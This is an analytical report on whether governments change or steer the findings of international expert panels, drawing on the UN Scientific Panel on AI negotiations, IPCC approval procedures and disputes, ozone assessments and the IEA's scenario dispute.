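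The G77's February statement called for a structure "akin to the IPCC". Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau to run the panel between meetings, and independent scientists chosen on merit would staff the working groups. The G77 repeated the plan in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) of 14 March, where it said the aim was to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". Neither statement mentions the plenary approving the text of reports, although the IPCC's plenary does this.

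The March statement responded to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), in which Costa Rica and Spain, who led the negotiations, summed up the first consultations. They had suggested independent experts and an open nomination process under a selection committee. The G77 "strongly" rejected the committee because, under its own plan, member states would elect the bureau.

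Over the next three months, the proposed link between governments and the Panel grew and then nearly disappeared. Costa Rica and Spain issued their first full text, the zero draft, on 19 March. CADE, a project that tracked the talks, summarises it in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Delegations went through the draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Two revisions followed within three weeks.

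| Draft (2025) | Who would pick the experts | Government channel |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee would oversee open nominations | The Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance, could suggest topics |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts | The General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to reports |
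| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 would appoint 40 experts; states would nominate half of that committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half | A new "Plenary on AI" would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and give it input |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General would recommend a list of 40 for the General Assembly to appoint | The Panel would update the General Assembly once a year "to hear views" |

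The first revision came closest to the developing countries' plan. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a Plenary on AI that would have been a permanent arm of the General Assembly. The Plenary would have helped choose the people who selected the experts, but it would have had no power to approve reports. The second revision, twenty days later, dropped the Plenary. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it also added explicit principles of independence and scientific rigour, and a requirement that the Panel's summary report not prescribe policy.

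Oweke writes that the developing countries wanted only a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, along with more say over nominations. That is much less than a plenary and an elected bureau. Oweke may be describing the bloc's final position, since positions soften in eight months of talks, and the bloc spoke of its "considerable flexibility" in the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) of 26 August, the day it joined the consensus on the UN General Assembly's resolution. The bloc also said it had pressed for meaningful participation in nominations and for a "strong intergovernmental framework".

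By the following February, the dispute had eased. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77 welcomed the Secretary-General's list of forty names and said it had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection. Governments that like the list have less reason to contest who drew it up, so the first appointment they dislike will be a better test.

### Write better rules

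Andresen, Skodvin and two colleagues set out the scholarly basis for putting the rules first well before anyone proposed an AI panel. Their *Science and politics in international environmental regimes* (2000) compares international arrangements on whaling, climate, ozone, acid rain and North Sea pollution. They examined how far governments had followed scientific advice in each case, and how much that depended on the design of the link between scientists and officials. They thought a design had to provide both integrity and involvement, the two terms in their subtitle, "between integrity and involvement".

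In 2018, Andresen and colleagues restated the argument that scientists need autonomy while they produce knowledge, and that governments need to be involved when that knowledge becomes advice they can use. Because these needs arise at different times, a panel can meet both if its rules separate the stages. The IPCC's drafts, for example, go through two rounds of scientific review before governments take up the summary.

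Tucker and colleagues arrive at rules from a different direction. They are worried about companies and donors as well as states, and they wrote a week after the UN Panel published its *Preliminary Report*. Together with the older work, their proposals make up this argument:

1. Experts need freedom when they weigh evidence, and contact with governments when they choose useful questions and explain the answers.
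2. Rules decide who has access at each stage. The name of the host on the cover does not.
3. The same host can run a network under very different rules.
4. Companies, donors and the host's own staff can bend findings too, and moving a network away from governments does nothing about them.
5. Clear published rules let outsiders notice when someone breaks them.
6. Experts should therefore bargain over the rules before they worry about the address.

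The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat both before and after the merger, yet the experts lost the power to approve their own reports.

Tucker and colleagues make five proposals, three of which the Panel could adopt on its own. It could publish its method for reaching conclusions, including how it treats minority views. It could also publish summaries of its deliberations and its responses to outside comments, and set out competing scientific positions where its members disagree. Tucker and colleagues thought the preliminary report had smoothed over disagreement and left readers with only the remark that "no member endorses every point".

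The other two proposals need the member states and the UN's staff. Donors would pay into a common pool, so that no government's money could be matched to a particular output. A firewall would separate the Panel's scientific work from its secretariat. Members would publish itemised declarations of their interests, and a standing committee would decide when someone had to withdraw from a discussion. In their words, "Transparency reveals influence; structural separation is what limits it." The measures that do the limiting are mostly the ones the Panel cannot adopt for itself. (One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so this is criticism from a friend.)

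Tucker and colleagues also doubt that keeping governments out makes the agenda independent. The preliminary report gave the most prominence to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and much less to the everyday harms of existing systems. Those priorities match the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues don't question anyone's integrity, but they object that the Panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the ranking reflects considered judgement or just who happened to be on the Panel.

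A rule can also make interference visible without forbidding it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which also proposed the council of forty states that could add footnotes, suggested that working groups publish their reports as preliminary drafts as soon as they approve them. The final versions would follow after consultation with the main expert committee. Under such a rule, anyone could compare the border-control report before and after officials commented on it. The state with the contract could still complain, but journalists would already have read the draft.

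Vague rules, though, leave the choice to whoever runs the office. Oweke reports that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the Panel's secretariat and hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. They did not write that down clearly. The second revision dropped the names of particular agencies and asked the Secretary-General to arrange support from existing resources. According to Tucker and colleagues, the secretariat was in the digital technology office by July 2026.

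An obvious objection to putting rules first is that governments write the rules and can rewrite them. GPAI's old terms protected its experts' reports quite well until a hosting contract ran out, and then the members replaced the terms in a few months. Defenders of the rules-first view can answer that the expiry date was itself a bad rule. But an expert network rarely has the bargaining power to get a better one, and it is weakest at the start, when the rules matter most.

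Andresen and colleagues also support this view less than their subject might suggest. They conclude that institutional design matters "but it is seldom decisive", and that the degree of conflict between governments over the problem matters more. Their ozone case went well partly because few firms made the harmful chemicals and substitutes were available. In the whaling case, the scientists belonged to the official body and had its formal attention, but in 1982 the governments banned commercial whaling although the scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach.

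They also don't treat all political control as harmful. They think global problems with deep conflicts require some control over the final stage, because otherwise poorer countries will not accept the experts as legitimate. Their position is close to the G77's on the final stage and close to that of the critics of government influence on everything before it. They measure success by whether governments followed the advice and whether the problem got better. A panel could do well on that measure because it had quietly dropped its hardest findings, so the comparison is good evidence about influence but only indirect evidence about independence.

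### Four questions of fact

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much sharpness is worth giving up for legitimacy, and evidence cannot settle that part. But each view also depends on claims about what happens in practice, which can be checked against the record of older bodies.

The three camps disagree about whether government approval changes findings or only wording. People who want governments out expect approved texts to lose numbers, names and causes. Those who want them in expect the same conclusions in fussier phrasing, and think a government's signature is worth that. Someone could check by comparing the draft, the approved summary and the underlying report. People who put rules first would add that the answer should depend on how approval works, particularly on whether a single state can block a sentence or needs allies.

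Governments can influence experts by approving their text, but less visible methods may have more effect. If governments steer experts through appointments, funding and the threat of closure, a panel could lack independence even when no government changes its text. The evidence for this is hard to interpret, because a government that drops an expert or cuts a budget usually gives an innocent explanation, which is sometimes true. A list of panels that suffered after publishing an awkward report would also mislead without a count of those that published one and carried on as before.

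The case for involving governments also depends on whether independent assessments influence them less than assessments they take part in. In *Governing with Evidence*, Pichler and König (2026) collected studies of advisory councils in six countries, including Germany and South Africa, and in the European Union. They concluded that neither maximum autonomy nor close alignment with politics guarantees impact. However, an international panel has to persuade many governments that distrust each other, while a national council advises only one.

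The remaining question is whether companies threaten independence more than governments do. The UN negotiators agreed that companies were a danger even while they disagreed about the danger from governments. According to Oweke, four of the Panel's forty members work mainly for large US technology firms. The European Union has since asked the Panel's co-chairs at a General Assembly session how they manage such ties, according to the *EU Statement* from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. If companies are the greater threat, escaping a government's veto could make matters worse, because a network without public money may have to ask the firms it studies for funding. Even a fully independent expert might need the maker's permission to test the border-control system.

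## Do governments change the findings when they approve the text?

GPAI's consensus rule lets any one of its 47 members block a sentence. If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to any given sentence, the probability that all 47 would accept it would be 0.98 to the power of 47, or about 39 per cent. Most sentences would therefore fail, even though each government on its own would accept 98 out of every 100.

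Under a rule that required more than a third of members to object, at least 16 of the 47 would have to object to block a sentence. If each had a 2 per cent chance of objecting, fewer than one sentence in a trillion would be blocked. Consensus also gets harder to reach as a body grows. In a plenary of 195 governments, the size of the IPCC, the same sentence would pass by consensus about 2 per cent of the time.

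The IPCC nevertheless publishes summaries of about 30 pages, so the model must leave something out. One omission is that governments don't object independently. Allies often dislike the same sentences, and a government with no strong view may follow an ally that has one. If the 47 members belonged to five blocs that always acted together, and each bloc had a 2 per cent chance of objecting, a sentence would pass about 90 per cent of the time.

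Objections also cluster on a few sentences. If nobody objects to 90 sentences in a 100-sentence summary, and each member has a 20 per cent chance of objecting to each of the other ten, the average chance is still 2 per cent. Under consensus, the 90 pass and the other ten almost certainly all fail. Someone who only counted sentences would report that 90 per cent had survived and miss that the contested ones were lost.

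| How members object | Chance of passing by consensus | Chance if more than a third must object |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 47 members independently, 2% of the time | 39% | Almost 100% |
| Five blocs, each acting as one, 2% of the time | 90% | Over 99% |
| Each member independently, 20% of the time, but only to awkward sentences | Almost 0% for awkward sentences, 100% for the rest | 98% for awkward sentences, 100% for the rest |

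The model also treats every objection as a veto. In practice, a delegate who dislikes a sentence usually asks for different wording, and the experts usually offer some. The possibility of a veto still matters, because experts who know that one delegation can hold out until the last night have a reason to accept weaker wording.

Governments also differ in how much they take part. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) counted who spoke when the IPCC approved the three main summaries of its latest assessment. About 30 governments did most of the talking. The EU and its member countries made 24 per cent of the recorded interventions, India 15 per cent, Saudi Arabia 11 per cent and the United States 9 per cent. Every government can object to the text, but only a few dozen have enough staff to do so throughout the week. Most countries that have attended the final approval sessions since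 1990 sent a single delegate, who cannot attend side meetings held at the same time.

### How the IPCC approves a report

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments *approve* a report's short Summary for Policymakers by agreeing on each line. They only *accept* the full report, which means they judge it comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through it line by line.

1. **Scoping.** Experts and officials draft an outline. The plenary decides whether to have a report at all and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.
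2. **Author selection.** Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect, chooses among them.
3. **Drafting and review.** The authors write a draft, which outside experts review. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks. The authors decide how to respond.
4. **Drafting the summary.** The co-chairs of the working group, who are bureau members, draft the summary with a team of authors. Governments comment in writing, and the team revises.
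5. **Line-by-line approval.** Delegates work through the summary with the authors in the room, usually for about a week.
6. **Acceptance.** Governments accept the full report, often more than 1,000 pages long. Its cover must state that they have not approved it "in detail".

A government can't count on getting its own candidates onto the author teams. For the latest assessment, the IPCC's bureau picked 721 authors from 2,858 nominations. But governments have power over the bureau, and in 2002 they replaced the IPCC's chair.

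Governments can influence the content earlier, through the outline. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, reports in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" in outlines. Governments can also stall the schedule, and a year's delay could keep a finding from negotiators more effectively than any edit. At a meeting in Bangkok in March 2026, they again failed to agree on when the next three-part report should come out, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026).

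Once a working group has approved a summary, the full IPCC plenary cannot change it, since every government could have attended the working group's session. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, but after acceptance they may make only minor editorial corrections and changes that bring the chapters into line with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. Governments' negotiations over the summary can therefore lead to changes in the underlying science chapters.

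The authors have less protection than people often assume. The summary has to be consistent with the full report, and under the procedure the coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to ensure this, but they have no vote. They rely on custom and on the embarrassment they could cause. According to De Pryck, governments generally can't change a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome recalled a 2014 session at which governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached agreement the next day.

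The consistency rule protects authors mainly from additions. If a delegate proposes a sentence that contradicts chapter 5, the authors can point to chapter 5. Deleting a sentence doesn't create a contradiction, so the authors must argue that readers need it, and they can lose that argument even if nothing in the remaining text is false.

The IPCC also has a way around deadlock that is not included in the arithmetic. Its members must use their best endeavours to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can record the differing views. When only a few delegations still object, a footnote in the summary can record their disagreement. But De Pryck found that delegates dislike being named in footnotes and usually ask for a note in the minutes instead. When many object, they tend to drop the disputed sentence.

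Under IPCC rules, the state with the face-recognition contract could probably get the error rates removed from the summary, but they would stay in the chapter. GPAI's plenary approves the whole document, so the same state could block the chapter too.

### Madrid, 1995

In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve a summary of the physical science of climate change. The authors had concluded that people were already affecting the climate, and their draft described the human influence as "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted. Hughes relates that Saudi delegates objected repeatedly and exchanged notes with Don Pearlman, a lobbyist who opposed action on climate change. (Most of the published accounts come from scientists and environmentalists who were on the other side of that argument.)

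After trying many alternatives, the meeting settled on "discernible". In the approved sentence, "the balance of evidence" suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". "Discernible" is weaker than "appreciable", because an influence can be large enough to detect without being large enough to matter. The main finding stayed, though, and the new word may have fitted the chapter better, since the chapter was about whether scientists could detect a human effect in the temperature record.

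Ben Santer, the chapter's convening lead author, revised it after the Madrid meeting, partly to match the summary. The loudest accusation of political interference came in June 1996, when the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the IPCC had removed cautious passages that scientists had already agreed. The IPCC replied that Santer had followed its procedures and had been responding to comments. A written list of changes, which authors must now supply, would have made the charge easier to check. An approval session can cast doubt on a finding even when the scientists get most of what they wanted, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrected the text or was a concession to governments.

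### Berlin, 2014

Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve a summary on how to cut emissions. They were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and one of the hardest questions was whether fast-growing developing countries should take on commitments like those of rich countries. Governments could use any chart that sorted countries into groups to argue their side.

The dispute began in the written comments, which Hughes compares. China complained that the draft concentrated on emissions from 2000 to 2010 and neglected long-term trends and emissions per person. A commenter whom Hughes places on the developed-country side called it biased to say that developed countries bore much of the responsibility because of their past emissions, and pointed out that developing countries had produced 48 per cent of emissions since 1850. Another commenter, from the developing-country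 side, asked for the removal of a phrase about the rapid growth of emissions from countries without Kyoto Protocol targets.

The delegates cut three figures and ten further panels that showed emissions by region or by countries' income. They also cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. The material remained in the full report.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote and published a letter of protest to the co-chairs. He said that nearly all the delegates treated any text at odds with their negotiating positions as unacceptable. This is the clustered case from the arithmetic, in which several sides object to the same few paragraphs. Some newspapers took the letter as an attack on the IPCC in general. Stavins objected in a follow-up post, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, saying he had criticized only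 the effect of government approval on one section of the summary.

The report's authors disagreed about the lesson, and some took the argument to *Science* that summer. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) covered the debate for a wider audience. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi wanted readers to pay more attention to the chapters and the technical summary, which governments are less likely to have toned down. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha thought that authors should work more closely with governments on such material and not try to keep it separate from politics.

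The second position is stronger than it may seem, because no way of grouping countries is neutral. Income groups draw attention to recent growth in countries such as China, while totals since 1850 draw attention to Europe and North America. A government that objected to one chart could fairly have asked for the other beside it. But the Berlin meeting published neither, which left people who read only the summary without a picture of which kinds of countries were driving the increase.

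### What the counts show

Two approval disputes are too few to show how summaries usually fare. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared the drafts that governments received for comment with the final texts of all eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 per cent.

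One study listed all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change and judged the purpose of each. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the plenary, after reading governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. The earlier revisions mostly concerned clarity and scientific rigour. In the plenary, a larger share concerned relevance to policy, extra examples and the balance or emphasis of expert judgements. On this evidence, most changes happen before the plenary, and those made during it have more to do with how to present a finding than with whether it is true.

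Mach and colleagues had inside knowledge of these revisions, which helped them judge why each one was made but also gave them a stake in the process. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary they studied most closely. Field called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* Their method also counts a new caveat in a central sentence and a small clarification in a table as one revision each.

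Politically sensitive passages mostly got longer during approval. One on the supposed pause in global warming grew from 54 words to 128, and one on global economic damage from 113 to 259. Word counts don't show whether the additions explained the findings or obscured them with qualifications.

Mach and colleagues compared the number of words deleted from each summary with the number added. In six of the eight summaries, governments and authors deleted between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they added. They deleted 33 per 100 in the Berlin summary and 47 in a 2007 summary on impacts. The meetings that approved these two summaries were notoriously bad-tempered. Mach and colleagues leave open whether disagreement caused the deletions or heavy rewriting beforehand caused the bad temper.

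The outcome also depends heavily on the particular meeting. In 2014, drafts of two summaries included a box of findings relevant to the UN climate convention's goal of avoiding dangerous climate change. Governments approved the box in the impacts summary after long discussion, and it grew by a third. They deleted it from the later synthesis report. The subject and the rule were the same both times, so neither easily explains the deletion. Mach and colleagues think that how scientists chair a session makes a large difference.

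*Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) examines governments' written comments, where most of the revisions start. Forty-two governments sent 4,954 comments on the draft of the 2022 summary on cutting emissions, an average of about 115 a page. The paper found that governments with more oil wealth tried harder to shape the text, as did small island states, whose survival may depend on deep emissions cuts. Governments concentrated on passages that could affect their own industries or people. The draft grew from 17,359 words to 22,212 after the comments.

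*The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026), by the same pair, reports that report authors worked about 31 per cent of comments into the text and that 8 per cent led to a deletion. The study's coders counted any change that responded to a comment. For example, the United States asked why solar and wind plants of similar total capacity supplied different shares of electricity, and the report authors added an explanation that improved the summary. They also agreed to India's request to delete the word "potential". The 31 per cent rate is therefore evidence that report authors respond to governments, but it doesn't show that nearly a third of governments' comments distorted the science.

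Crippa and Bayer also found that authors were more receptive to comments from their own governments. In their model, a government's comment had a 43 per cent chance of acceptance if the team responsible for the passage included no academics working in that country, and a 63 per cent chance if about a third of the team were such academics. The effect was weak among authors employed by ministries, companies and other organisations. Crippa and Bayer attribute this to career incentives rather than direct pressure, which should have worked best on governments' own officials. Academics may hope for appointments, or for government money in research areas that an IPCC report has made prominent.

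Crippa and Bayer tested for favouritism in a survey experiment. They showed IPCC authors invented sentences and comments, and randomly varied which government each comment was attributed to. Academics were no more likely to accept a comment attributed to their own government. Crippa and Bayer suggest that favouritism disappears when an author decides alone and cannot justify the choice by appeal to the full report. A simpler explanation is that officials know the research done in their own country and so send comments that its academics find sensible. The experiment had 167 participants and would have needed about 400 to detect an effect of the size it measured, so it can't settle whether the favouritism is real. If it is, it occurs when authors respond to comments rather than in the plenary.

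### Emphasis, omission and reversal

The evidence looks less confusing when changes of emphasis, omissions and reversals are considered separately. A change of emphasis alters how strongly or prominently a finding appears, an omission removes it, and a reversal leaves readers with the opposite of the conclusion in the chapters.

Governments routinely change the emphasis of the text, and they push in both directions. When they approved the IPCC's first assessment in 1990, the American delegation wanted more stress on uncertainty and the Soviet delegation more on possible benefits for farming. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had weakened the message of the 2023 synthesis summary. It drew on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), whose writers were the only media allowed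 into the room.

Omissions are less common but do more harm, because governments tend to leave out the findings that bear on their current negotiations. Some omissions happen before the session and leave no trace. De Pryck describes authors and bureau members going through drafts to work out which statements they can defend and which a government would refuse to accept. This may lead them to censor themselves, although they sometimes decide to keep a sentence and argue for it.

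Neither De Pryck nor Mach and colleagues describe governments reversing a finding. The consistency rule probably explains much of this, since the authors sit on the podium and can quote their own chapters. Governments also approve findings they dislike. In 2018 the Trump administration joined the consensus on the summary of a report about limiting warming to 1.5°C, then asked for the minutes to state that its approval was not an endorsement. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a UN decision to "welcome" the report. That dispute was about how the report would be used, and the findings had already been published.

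On this record, governments at the IPCC rarely make experts publish something false, but they sometimes stop them from telling policymakers something true and important. The damage is limited because the chapters are still published, and because the IPCC releases the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished. The studies of the comments depended on these files.

### Ozone assessments without a vote

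Governments do not approve the text of scientific assessments under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 6, governments review the treaty's controls at least every four years and convene panels of experts beforehand. The panels report their conclusions to the governments through the treaty's secretariat. The scientists who write the assessment agree on its executive summary among themselves and then release it.

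The panel's scientists have used that freedom to publish awkward findings. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had unexpectedly risen after 2012. They wrote that emissions from eastern Asia had increased, but that the country or countries responsible had not yet been identified. In a consensus plenary, any government in the region could have asked them to remove the reference to eastern Asia. Instead, the scientists themselves decided, based on the measurements, to name the region but not a country.

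The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval rules. Ozone was a comparatively easy problem, as Andresen and colleagues found, so governments had less reason to fight over the science. Governments had also agreed on what to do about CFCs long before 2018, whereas in Berlin they were still arguing over who should cut emissions. The ozone panels do show that governments will act on assessments whose text they never approved, at least when they have already decided to solve the problem.

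### A test for the OECD's AI reports

Nobody appears to have published a similar study of AI reports. The nearest test would be to compare the experts' drafts with the texts that governments declassified, using reports that GPAI's plenary has approved since the merger. Researchers would need at least three versions of each report: the first full draft, the one sent to the plenary, and the one the plenary approved. They could then tell which changes the secretariat made in response to comments and which ones members made in the final round.

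Two coders who didn't know the order of the versions could mark each finding as unchanged, weakened, strengthened, missing or reversed, and note whether the names of countries and companies were kept. Simple totals would mislead, because a report can keep 90 of its 100 sentences and lose the ten that mattered. Before seeing the final text, the coders should rate how awkward each finding would be for a member government, then check whether awkward findings fared worse than harmless ones in the same report. If they fared about the same, the veto in the rules would look much less important in practice.

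ONE AI's confidentiality terms keep researchers from seeing its files, so the OECD would have to release them, as the IPCC does with its own. Until then, researchers could only compare approved reports with the same experts' other publications, which is less precise because people write differently for a journal than for a ministry.

Even the OECD's files might not go back far enough, because the secretariat writes the drafts. Researchers would also need the experts' notes from before drafting began, or interviews with the experts. If the official who wrote the border-control report left the error rates out of the first draft, comparing drafts would not reveal the omission.

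## Can governments steer experts through appointments, money and closure?

A host government can influence experts' work without editing it, by replacing the experts, threatening their budget, making life hard for the staff or letting the mandate run out. Comparing drafts will not reveal this influence, so researchers need to know what the experts had said, what the government then did, and whether the experts' later work changed.

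### The IPCC loses its chair

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist and chief scientist at the World Bank, became the IPCC's unpaid chair in 1996. He publicly argued that people were warming the climate, mainly by burning oil and coal, and had to change course. On 6 February 2001, seventeen days after George W. Bush became president, the White House's environmental policy office received a memo from ExxonMobil that included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?"

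According to Climate Files, an online archive of documents from the climate debate, whoever wrote the memo also asked whether three Clinton-era officials had lost their positions of influence. The writer suggested that two prominent climate sceptics, Richard Lindzen and John Christy, help manage American participation in the IPCC, and argued for delaying the assessment then under way.

When Watson's term expired a year later, the State Department did not renominate him. Energy lobbyists had urged this for a year, according to Revkin's *New York Times* article *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel* (2002). On the day the story appeared, lobbyists for energy and car companies were due at the State Department to press for the rival candidate, the Indian engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri. On 19 April 2002 the IPCC's member governments chose Pachauri by 76 votes to 49 (*Watson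 Dumped from Climate Panel*, Physics Today, 2002).

The memo's effect is harder to establish than its contents. White House officials told Revkin that it had no bearing on their decisions about the panel. ExxonMobil told BBC News that none of its employees wrote the memo, that the company only passed it on, and that it had no official position on who should be chair. IPCC delegates gave Physics Today three other reasons for the American vote: it helped relations with India, it let the United States say it was supporting developing countries and, most important, an IPCC without an American chair would have less influence in US politics. The last reason implies a wish to reduce the panel's influence, but the administration could have had that wish without being lobbied.

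The United States also couldn't decide the election alone. Watson lost by 27 votes, so he would have needed fourteen governments to switch sides. Europe and nearly all other industrialised countries wanted to keep him, and they renominated him after the United States refused to. Japan and the developing countries voted with the United States. India had nominated Pachauri the previous September, and developing countries had wanted a bigger part in the IPCC since its early years. A last-minute British proposal for the two men to share the job failed. Some of the 76 governments that voted for Pachauri may have followed the United States, but the totals don't show how many.

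The IPCC's findings did not soften under its new chair, if American officials had hoped they would. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC judged it "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66 per cent, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely", or at least 90 per cent. Pachauri told Physics Today that the world had to go far beyond the cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that Bush had rejected.

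Pachauri wanted the agenda to include more work on particular regions and on the social effects of climate change, especially in poorer countries. A chair can influence the agenda, but hundreds of scientists write the chapters, so replacing the chair does little to change their conclusions.

Appointments could have more influence in a small network. Under ONE AI's terms, the OECD's secretariat selects the co-chairs, who decide which experts stay. In the border-control case, the state with the contract might never need its veto if the co-chair who had pushed for the topic were replaced by one who preferred to study farming.

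### One list of forty names

The UN General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's first members on 12 February 2026. The Secretary-General had picked forty people from more than 2,600, Digital Watch reported. Governments voted on the list as a whole, with no rival candidates to choose between.

The United States asked for a recorded vote and opposed the list. Its representative called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and told the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States objected to the Panel's work in general, not to any of the forty people on the list. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with America's European allies in favour, Newsday reported. Only Paraguay joined the United States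 in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about one member, the expert Russia had nominated, saying that this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a large state-owned bank. In effect, Ukraine accused Russia of steering the Panel through an appointment. The Panel had not yet done any work, so Ukraine could not point to bias in it. One member in forty can't decide the Panel's conclusions alone, but could have more influence in a small group that drafts a single chapter.

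Voting on the whole list protects individual experts. A government that dislikes one of them has to oppose the other thirty-nine as well, so it can't single out one person, as happened to Watson. But this also protects an expert with a real conflict of interest. Ukraine supported the Panel, so it could only abstain, and all forty experts took their seats.

The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether governments influenced the membership. They had a better opportunity earlier, when the Secretary-General was cutting 2,600 candidates to forty. A government that persuaded his staff to drop a name at that stage would not have needed to speak in the Assembly.

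### The scenario that came back

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is the closest of these cases to GPAI. Industrialised countries set it up after the 1970s oil crisis as an autonomous body within the OECD framework, and member governments pay for it. Its analysts are employees rather than outside experts, so the case shows how money affects the staff who draft a host's reports.

The agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* describes several scenarios, which the agency insists are not forecasts. Until 2020 these included a Current Policies Scenario, which counted only measures already in force. After the agency dropped it, the most cautious remaining scenario was Stated Policies, which also counts firm plans that the agency expects governments to carry out. In the 2023 and 2024 editions, that scenario showed global demand for coal, oil and gas peaking before 2030, a result that the oil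 industry and many Republicans in Congress disputed.

The IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario in November 2025. The table compares the two, using figures from The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025), Evans and Nam in *IEA* (2025), and the agency's commentary, *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025).

| | Current Policies | Stated Policies |
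|---|---|---|
| What counts | Measures already in force | Those measures, plus firm plans the agency finds credible |
| Fuel use of new cars in Japan after 2030 | Stays at about 4 litres per 100 km | Falls to about 3 litres by 2050 |
| Oil demand (100 million barrels a day in 2024) | Grows to 113 million by 2050 | Peaks at 102 million by 2030 |
| Electric share of vehicle sales in 2035 | About 40 per cent | Half |
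| Warming by 2100 | 2.9°C | 2.5°C |

Despite its name, the IEA's Current Policies scenario depends on pessimistic assumptions about technology as well as on existing law. The agency's modellers assumed that weak grids, scarce finance and similar obstacles would slow the spread of new technologies, often to below their recent pace. The IEA explained this openly before publishing the outlook.

American pressure had been building for more than a year. In early 2024 two senior Republicans, Senator John Barrasso and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, complained to the agency about its projections. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, replied that the old scenario "was not a policy-neutral approach" because it left out policies that governments had announced and meant to enact, according to Axios' *IEA defends energy outlooks in letter to GOP* (2024). Barrasso's report for the Senate Energy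 and Natural Resources Committee that December called the decision to drop the old scenario short-sighted.

In July 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the IEA's projected peaks "total nonsense" and said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw its support. That month a House committee approved a spending bill, and the Republican report attached to it called for ending US funding of the agency (Dabbs, 2025, *House appropriators look to cancel funding for IEA*).

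The agency denied to the *Financial Times*, whose article The Irish Times reprinted, that it had brought the scenario back because of American pressure. It said the outlook had become more uncertain, and that it had discussed its approach with "all our member governments", who wanted multiple scenarios. In its commentary, it said it had dropped the scenario during the turmoil of the pandemic and that there was now "merit in revisiting" it.

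These explanations fit poorly with the earlier ones. In 2020 the agency found it "difficult to imagine" that the world would follow the Current Policies path. In 2024 Birol objected to the method, and the end of the pandemic doesn't resolve that objection. If the agency consulted all its members about which scenarios to include, that included the member threatening to leave.

There is still a plausible innocent explanation. By late 2025 the United States had given notice that it was leaving the Paris climate agreement, so it was easier than in 2020 to imagine governments dropping their plans, and users of the outlook might reasonably want that possibility modelled. The agency's original decision may also have been a response to pressure from the other side, since campaigners had complained that the old scenario understated the growth of renewable energy.

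Pressure probably affected the scenario's return and its prominence. Evans and Nam note in Carbon Brief that it came first in the running order and the data tables, although the text mentioned Stated Policies slightly more often. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Latta* welcomed the change as a return to the agency's core mission.

There is less sign that pressure changed the older findings. Under Stated Policies, coal was still at or near its peak and oil still peaked around 2030. The peak in gas demand did move, from before 2030 to about 2035, but the agency cut none of the data readers need to question that change. In the terms used for the IPCC's summaries, this was a change of emphasis, because the agency kept its finding and put a second one ahead of it.

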